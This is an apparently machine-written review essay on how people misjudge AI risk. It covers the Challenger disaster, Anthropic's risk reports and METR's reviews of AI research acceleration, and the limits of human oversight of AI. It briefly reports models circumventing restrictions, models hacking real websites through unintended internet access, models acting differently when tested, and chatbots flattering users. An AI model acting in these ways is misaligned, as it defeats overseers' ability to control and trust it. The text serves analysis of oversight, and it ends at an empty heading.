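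The 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the risk was as low as the managers estimated. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99 to the 24th power, or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance was almost 100%. The clean record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.27, while the loss of the 25th flight favoured the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

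The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records of the case, concluded that the managers hadn't knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. They had followed NASA's procedures, and each decision to accept some damage made slightly more damage seem normal the next time. She called this the normalization of deviance.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) says that normalised deviance may also occur at companies that use AI, if teams keep proceeding despite concerns they have already identified. It could happen at developers too. They release models with known faults, such as a tendency to work around restrictions, and so far no release has caused a catastrophe. As with the shuttle, 24 such releases without a catastrophe hardly help to show whether the risk per release is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

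A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle, because each new model differs from the last, while the shuttle's rings were much the same on every flight. Developers sometimes extend a judgement about current models to later ones anyway. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by two of its models as very low but not negligible, and argued that the rating would also apply to future models within a stated scope. Stating the scope was a sensible precaution because it gave the company a point at which to reassess the risk. NASA's launch constraint provided a similar point, but the agency repeatedly waived the constraint.

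The comparison is imperfect in other ways. NASA could consult the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which about 1 in 25 had failed, so an estimate of 1 in 100,000 should have looked absurd. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Thiokol could also have chilled a ring and measured how slowly it sprang back, and the ring would have behaved the same way in flight, whereas an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Finally, people remember Thiokol's engineers because they were right, but nobody yet knows whether the people most worried about AI are right.

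### What Anthropic said about the speed of its research

The best-documented recent disagreement between a developer and an outside assessor is about how much AI is speeding up AI research. If models help build their successors, a company may produce dangerous systems faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has an early-warning threshold, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

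Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The evaluation group METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall figure above 2 "seems plausible". From the private report's numbers, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

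The two sides disagreed less about the danger than this suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they hadn't. A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. But someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was safely below its limit, when its own staff thought it might be above it.

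Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speed-up was hard to determine. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In a filing eight days earlier, it had admitted that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

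METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the earlier pace. A composite of many benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Public benchmark data alone therefore can't show whether the pace had more than doubled. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

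### Other cases, in both directions

An earlier review was more critical of the company's reasoning but more favourable to its conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May, but said that the report's evidence was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen nothing else. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that had a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, repeated that criticism. Nine months after the February report, Anthropic was reporting a partial speed-up to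 investors.

In other cases the assessor had few complaints, or outsiders were too relaxed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the company's evidence generally clear, with room for more analysis in places. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up surprised many outside researchers, including its own team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. People inside the companies had been warning about this for months, and Mowshowitz asks why others hadn't believed them.

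Nearly all these cases involve one developer and one assessor, so they can't show how often developers in general misjudge their systems. They may also make Anthropic look worse than its rivals, because outsiders can't find faults in a rival's risk report if the rival hasn't written one.

### Bias or commercial interest

A reassuring statement from a developer has at least two possible explanations. The staff may overestimate how safe their system is, which would be a bias, or they may be less confident than they say, which would suggest that the company's interests shaped the statement. Comparing private documents with public ones helps to distinguish the two, because managers who are as confident in private as in public probably mean what they say. Vaughan's work on NASA's records supports the view that managers were sincere in the Challenger case.

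The August report, by contrast, shows that misperception can't explain why Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring, because its staff had written privately that the speed-up might exceed 2. This doesn't prove a commercial motive, since the writers may have thought that "not yet by a factor of 2" accurately summarised an estimate just below 2.

It isn't clear which wording would have been more profitable. Meeting the threshold brings extra work and unwelcome attention, but a company preparing to sell shares may gain from the news that its models are speeding up its research. Some critics say that developers play down dangers for profit, while others say that developers exaggerate them for profit. Both groups use the same incentive to explain opposite behaviour, so the incentive alone explains little.

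A charge of bias would need much more evidence than the missing survey answer, since anyone can miscount one answer. If a reviewer collected 20 such slips from many reports and 18 of them made the risk look smaller, chance would be a poor explanation, because at least 18 of 20 random slips would make the risk look smaller only about once in 5,000 times. The reviewer would still not know whether the staff had fooled themselves or meant to fool others.

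An experiment like Babcock and Loewenstein's could distinguish bias from dishonesty. Researchers would give a developer's safety staff the test results of several models, with the models' names removed for half of the staff. Each person would privately predict what later testing would find and receive a bonus for accuracy. If staff rated their own company's model as safer only when they knew whose it was, they would be biased rather than dishonest, since a dishonest answer would cost them money. No developer seems to have published such an experiment, and the evidence that people with a stake in test results misread them comes from other fields.

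### What developers know that outsiders don't

Developers can reply that they know their systems best, and in an important sense they do. An outsider who distrusted everything the developer said would have very little to assess. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. For its autumn assessment, METR did not try the unreleased models at all.

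Developers also publish warnings that damage their own interests. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and said it had no plans to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's report, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones it disclosed, but wouldn't have expected the company to reveal them all.

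Some of those disclosures, however, show that a developer can be wrong about its own safeguards. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off for those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic made its February judgement without knowing about the gap, and later revised its rating for the worse. Mowshowitz also describes a case in which models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

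These failures can be explained without bias, because the people writing the reports lacked the facts. But they weaken the argument from inside knowledge. Staff who believe a filter is running have no reason to check it, and an outsider who asks to see the logs might discover sooner that it isn't.

### Criteria written before the results

A developer can limit motivated reasoning by writing down, before testing begins, which results would stop a release. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large, publicly funded American trials of treatments for heart disease. In 2000, researchers began to register each trial's main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, such as the standard care that new treatments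 were compared with, so advance registration may explain only part of the drop.

Written criteria still leave room for judgement if their terms are loose. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. A few days later, Anthropic, applying the same policy, said it had met the threshold only on the basis of what it expected. A tighter criterion would name the data, the baseline period and the statistical assumptions. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so anyone who chooses the assumptions after seeing the results can also choose the answer. Mowshowitz expects developers to rationalise as a release approaches, and wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, which is more a matter of keeping commitments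 than of judgement.

### Outside assessors

An outside assessor has no launch to protect but may still depend on the developer. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 without pay, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms that let the company veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could say where redactions mattered, but Anthropic still decided which evidence the public saw.

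An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these terms could matter a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly placed some factories in a scheme where a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors in the scheme were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Repeat measurements may help less with AI, because the risk from a model is harder to measure again than pollution. But a government could still assign AI auditors at random and pay them from a central fund.

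### Measurements in place of impressions

People can badly misjudge their own work. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be cautious about newer surveys. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

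The two figures may be compatible, because they measure different things. Cotra assumes that better methods are only one source of progress and computing power is another, so doubling overall progress would require methods to improve two to three times as fast. If discovering methods depends equally on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to increase four- to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because the easy ideas run out sooner. Her estimate is close to what the staff reported, but it depends heavily on those assumptions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

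Murphy and Matthews propose replacing overall impressions with 64 observable factors. An assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, how often such incidents have happened before, and how many people a wrong decision would affect, instead of directly judging how likely a biased decision is. The framework is meant mainly for companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. There is good evidence for the general idea. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found that predictions made by formula were about 10% more accurate on average than those of experts who combined the same kind of information in their heads. However, researchers in those studies could check the predictions against outcomes, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

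A list of factors can also create false confidence, as the shortened diagrams of car trouble did. In its August report, Anthropic names eight routes by which a misaligned model could do great harm and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight routes the company has thought of is little evidence against the others. He also points out that the harm in the Hugging Face break-in was mostly incidental, and the report's definition leaves out incidental harm.

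Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure of its "low" rating for automated research in August because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When a test can no longer measure improvement, staff have to rely on surveys and impressions until someone builds a harder one. Developers would do better to build and calibrate the replacement while the old test still works, so that they can score the same models on both.

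## Human supervision of AI and reliance on AI advice

After a developer releases an AI system, other people have to supervise it. A caseworker approves its decisions on benefits, a doctor reads a scan alongside the system's assessment, or an officer confirms a target it has selected. Many laws and political statements assume that these people will notice when the system is wrong and be able to stop it. Psychologists have tested for decades how well people notice a machine's errors, and the results are mixed at best.

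### What governments have promised

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed requirements for human oversight of AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits and "duly monitor" their operation. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that people may trust the output automatically or too much, a tendency the article calls "automation bias". They must be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

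The unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that organisations that use the systems must also ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by picking a face out of a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. *Article 14*, an unofficial copy of the law, includes an exemption for police, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers this double check disproportionate.

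These rules require companies to make supervision possible, which is easier to verify than whether the supervision works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that he wants the G20 countries to agree on, though so far they bind nobody. The first is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The government's own AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof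 they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much weaker because it covers only the decision to launch major operations.

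In China's written account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. The headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers some of what the two governments had put in writing in September. It lists a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no commitment to keep a person in any decision. In November 2024, the White House recorded a narrower commitment, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear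 weapons.

Even a signed promise of human involvement would leave a lot open. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, describes five levels of automation:

1. The machine offers options and a person chooses.
2. The machine picks an action and carries it out once a person approves.
3. The machine acts unless a person vetoes the action.
4. The machine acts and then informs a person.
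5. The machine acts without informing anyone.

Bessent's wording would allow a general to spend a day choosing between plans or to have ten seconds to veto a strike, since the general is involved in the decision in both cases.

### Automation bias and distrust of machines

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have raised doubt. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Generic risks and biases*, part of its guidance for parliaments, defines it more loosely as valuing an algorithm's conclusions more highly than human analyses. That definition also includes justified reliance, such as trusting a calculator over one's own mental arithmetic.

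Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow a wrong instruction although other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues produced both in a 1999 experiment with a simple flight simulator. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted the instructions and the researchers had said the instruments were always reliable.

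Experience helps professionals somewhat. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often they gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

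The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have missed how much the less experienced doctors relied on it.

People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. By contrast, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that members of the public gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm. But people who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made their forecasts less accurate.

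Distrust of a machine sometimes prevents a disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five and that the system was too new to trust, so he correctly reported a false alarm. But an officer who dismissed a true alarm for the same reasons would have made a terrible mistake. Supervisors therefore need to be able to tell when the machine is wrong, and they can't do that through general trust or suspicion.

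### Knowing a little about AI

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friend or foe. After giving a first answer, many participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as more or less thoroughly tested. Participants could then change their answer.

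Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser's competence was described also affected their choices.

If officials follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could turn a sceptical official into an overtrusting one. The experiment can't establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing knowledge rather than teaching them about AI, and people who choose to learn about AI may differ in other ways from people who don't. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and a trained air-defence crew might behave differently.

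### Are people and AI better together?

People often defend human supervision of AI by arguing that a person and a machine will correct each other's mistakes. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

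| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. People who were better than the AI at a task seemed to know when to take its advice, while those who were worse often overruled it when it was right. Combinations did worst on decisions, such as spotting fake reviews or diagnosing disease. They did better at creating things such as text and images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

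AI systems have improved a lot since 2023, so many more tasks now belong in the last row. Later trials with language models have mostly found the same difficulty. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2024 that doctors diagnosing written cases had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the British public decided what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. The AI models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, partly because they left out details and overlooked correct suggestions. They did no better than people who used their usual sources. Those models are now old, but a better model would not by itself stop users from leaving out symptoms.

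Human supervision can serve purposes other than improving average accuracy, such as taking responsibility, explaining a decision to a claimant, or stopping a rare and terrible mistake. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions and 50 are mistaken. A supervisor stops 60% of the mistaken ones, which is 30, and wrongly stops 4% of the 950 good ones, which is 38. The total number of errors rises from 50 to 58. If the actions are small payments, the agency would do better without the supervisor. If they are air strikes, and a mistaken strike is 100 times worse than a wrongly cancelled one, the supervisor prevents as much harm as 3,000 wrongly cancelled strikes would cause, while wrongly cancelling 38.

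### Green's objection

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms in government. He argued that people mostly can't provide this oversight, as the experiments on automation bias suggest. If the oversight doesn't work, he argued, its main effect is to make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can cite the person who makes the final decision as a reason to adopt software it could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person, and the vendor can say that its product only gave advice.

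From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks gave lack of time and fear of their superiors as reasons for not making changes. This suggests that the software in effect made the decision for many people, although clerks formally had the final say. The low rate of changes alone does not prove that clerks were failing to check, since a very accurate system would need few corrections.

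Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, under this proposal an agency would have to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and the plan would then need democratic review and approval. Green also wants agencies to show evidence that any human check they rely on works.

His first objection has much more evidence behind it than his second, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. To show the second, a researcher would have to find agencies that would have rejected a system if they couldn't promise a human check. Some agencies might have adopted the system anyway, with nobody checking its decisions. Institutional review also doesn't remove the need for a person to check individual decisions, because a committee that approves a benefits system in March cannot see that the system has misread one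 claimant's file in October.

### Making the check work

Defenders of human oversight reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions, which agencies can change. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, accept that a person "in the loop" may understand too little, have too little time, or suffer from automation bias. They argue for training people's judgement and character, as armies already do. In their example, an AI system marks someone as a threat, and a person watching the video sees that the suspect is unarmed. They also think people can notice reasons that no designer could have listed in advance for not attacking a lawful target. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test any training.

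One experiment suggests that training does not fully protect people from errors in AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult a chatbot's recommendations on six cases, but for half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped, but the training clearly did not prevent serious mistakes.

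A second remedy is to require a minimum time for each decision. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers had described spending about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had marked. The army disputed his account and said that its analysts examine every target independently. If the officers' description is accurate, a human approved each strike with almost no checking. A minimum time would rule out the worst cases, though people with more time can still accept a machine's advice without checking it.

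In a 2021 study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested having people decide before they see the AI's answer, along with similar measures. Participants given these designs relied less on wrong AI suggestions than those who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so staff in a busy office will be tempted to switch them off.

Overseers also need authority to reject a system's advice. The AI Act requires this, but a clerk who must explain every disagreement with the system to a superior, and never an agreement, will learn to agree. An agency could require clerks to explain a sample of both. It could also avoid penalizing anyone who stops a system in good faith, even if the system turns out to have been right.

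The most useful reply to Green is to test the overseers. An agency can insert cases with known errors into the ordinary workload and count how many each person catches. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which helps because people miss more when there is rarely anything to find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. People who supervise an accurate AI system also have few errors to find unless some are planted.

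An agency that tests supervisors with planted errors has to plant enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20, their true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. With 120 of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. The agency also has to count how often supervisors reject correct output, or a supervisor could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. And the planted errors must resemble the real ones. An agency can easily invent a misread pay slip, but nobody knows what the mistakes of a system more capable than its supervisors would look like, so good results on planted errors are weak evidence that supervisors would catch those mistakes.

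### Leaders who consult AI

Politicians and executives also ask AI for advice on their own decisions. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. Nobody reviews these conversations the way a supervisor reviews a benefits decision, and chatbots tend to agree with the person asking.

In three experiments with 3,285 participants, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political topics with chatbots instructed either to agree with them or to challenge them. A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Those who talked to an agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average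 on qualities such as intelligence. The increase in certainty came mainly from the one-sided facts the chatbots presented, and flattery mostly made the conversations more enjoyable. Telling a chatbot to drop the compliments may therefore not protect a minister from becoming more certain.

In another set of experiments, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people consider personal conflicts, and some discussed a real one with a chatbot. Those who got agreeable answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The researchers also found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, so the agreeable answers were close to how ordinary chatbots behaved at the time.

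Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) explain why even a careful person can be misled by a chatbot. When someone with a theory asks for examples, the chatbot supplies true ones selected because they fit the theory. A person who treats them as fresh observations of the world becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. In one test, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sequences of numbers. A standard chatbot made its users more confident and left most of them with the wrong rule. About five times as many people found the rule when the examples were drawn at random from all those that obeyed it. An official who asks for cases in which light regulation of a technology worked will get some, and should also ask what cases drawn at random from a complete list would look like.

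José Parra-Moyano and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of how AI advice affects leaders. More than 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chip company Nvidia a month ahead. Some then talked to colleagues and others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone predicted again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts were worse than those of people who had talked to colleagues. But all the forecasts were for a single share price, so one unexpected month could have reversed which group was more accurate. The study is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT increased confidence than that it made forecasts less accurate.

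AI help can also make people misjudge their own performance. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT. The participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. This is overestimation, the first of the three forms of overconfidence. The programmers in METR's study made a similar mistake when they thought AI had made them faster, though it had slowed them down. A policy adviser who drafts a convincing analysis with AI may likewise think they understand it better than they do, and then defend it too confidently before a committee.

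### When AI advice corrects people

Advice from the same kind of system can also make people more accurate. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One version followed the methods of superforecasters, and another was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. People with either assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that offered no forecasts. Surprisingly, even the overconfident assistant helped. Without one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

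AI can even change firmly held beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) instructed GPT-4 Turbo to argue against conspiracy theories with people who believed them, using evidence that addressed each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This made people's beliefs more accurate because the researchers had told the model to argue against a false belief. A chatbot told to argue for it might have been just as persuasive.

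These experiments and the ones on agreeable chatbots differ mainly in what the AI was told to do. Leaders can therefore ask for the best case against their plan, or describe two options without revealing which they prefer. Kristersson said he had asked chatbots, among other things, whether his government should think the complete opposite. Writing down one's own answer before seeing the AI's lowers accuracy only slightly compared with seeing the AI's first. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system designed for collaboration in a study of 70 clinicians. Those who saw its diagnosis first scored 85%, those who committed to their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%.

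The written answer can also help an office check whether its staff still supervise the AI. The House of Lords Library, drawing on the International AI Safety Report of 2025, describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight of AI systems. Good advice makes this more likely, because checking it seldom seems worth the effort. An office that records its own forecast, the AI's forecast and the final decision can score all three once the outcome is known. If the final decisions do worse than the AI's forecasts, staff are overruling good advice. Nobody is supervising the AI if the decisions match its forecasts every time, including when the forecasts proved wrong.

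## Whether group deliberation and training correct errors

Groups make most decisions about AI, such as whether to release a model or pass a bill, so colleagues can catch each other's mistakes. Organisations can also train their staff to make fewer mistakes. Both methods have worked in experiments, but mostly on problems whose answers people could check soon afterwards. It is much less certain whether they work on questions such as how likely an AI catastrophe is.

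### Why people might reason better together

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. They proposed that people making a case look for reasons on their own side and settle for weak ones, but are more demanding when they hear someone else's case. A person thinking alone therefore produces one-sided reasons that nobody else checks, while members of a group check what the others were too lazy or biased to check themselves.

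In a 2016 study by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, participants solved logic problems and explained their answers. They then judged explanations presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. Of those who didn't notice, more than half rejected their own explanation, and they rejected bad explanations more often than good ones.

Groups can do far better than individuals on a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards might show E, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 75% of groups solved the puzzle, compared with 9% of students working alone.

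For Mercier and Sperber's argument to hold, group members must really disagree, since otherwise nobody looks for flaws, and they must care more about finding the right answer than about winning. Deliberation also works better when someone can demonstrate the right answer. A student who sees why the 7 card matters in the Wason selection task can quickly show the others, but nobody in a meeting can demonstrate whether a future model would escape human control.

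Without such a demonstration, a group may only amplify what most of its members already think. If eleven people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 75% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 25% of the time, and a larger committee would do even worse.

Groups also spend much of their time on what everyone already knows. A 2012 review by Li Lu and colleagues of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the decisive facts were split among members than when every member had all of them. At an AI developer, a tester may have seen a model switch off a log, while an engineer knows that the customer version has no backup log. Either fact may seem too minor to mention to someone who doesn't know the other.

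### When discussion makes opinions more extreme

In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. In ten groups, each from a single city, the participants discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. They recorded their opinions privately before and after.

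On all three subjects, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. The biggest change was in Colorado Springs, where average support for the treaty fell from about 5 to about 3 on a ten-point scale. Members of the same group also came to agree more with one another, even in their private answers. Psychologists use the term "group polarisation" for this shift toward a more extreme version of the group's original view.

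One cause is that nearly every argument people hear in a like-minded group supports the same view. Changing one's mind after hearing a good new argument is reasonable, but people should allow for the arguments that nobody in the group was likely to make. Another cause is that people want the group's approval, so they strengthen their own view when they discover that others hold it more strongly.

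The Colorado groups were small and had neither a moderator nor balanced briefing papers. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls provide both and mix people with different views. In a 2019 poll of this kind with about 500 American voters, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals they had been furthest apart on. Deliberation can reduce or increase polarisation, depending on who takes part and how the organisers run it. A developer's launch team and a group campaigning for a pause are both more like the Colorado groups, since people tend to join them because they already agree.

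### Whether skill with numbers helps

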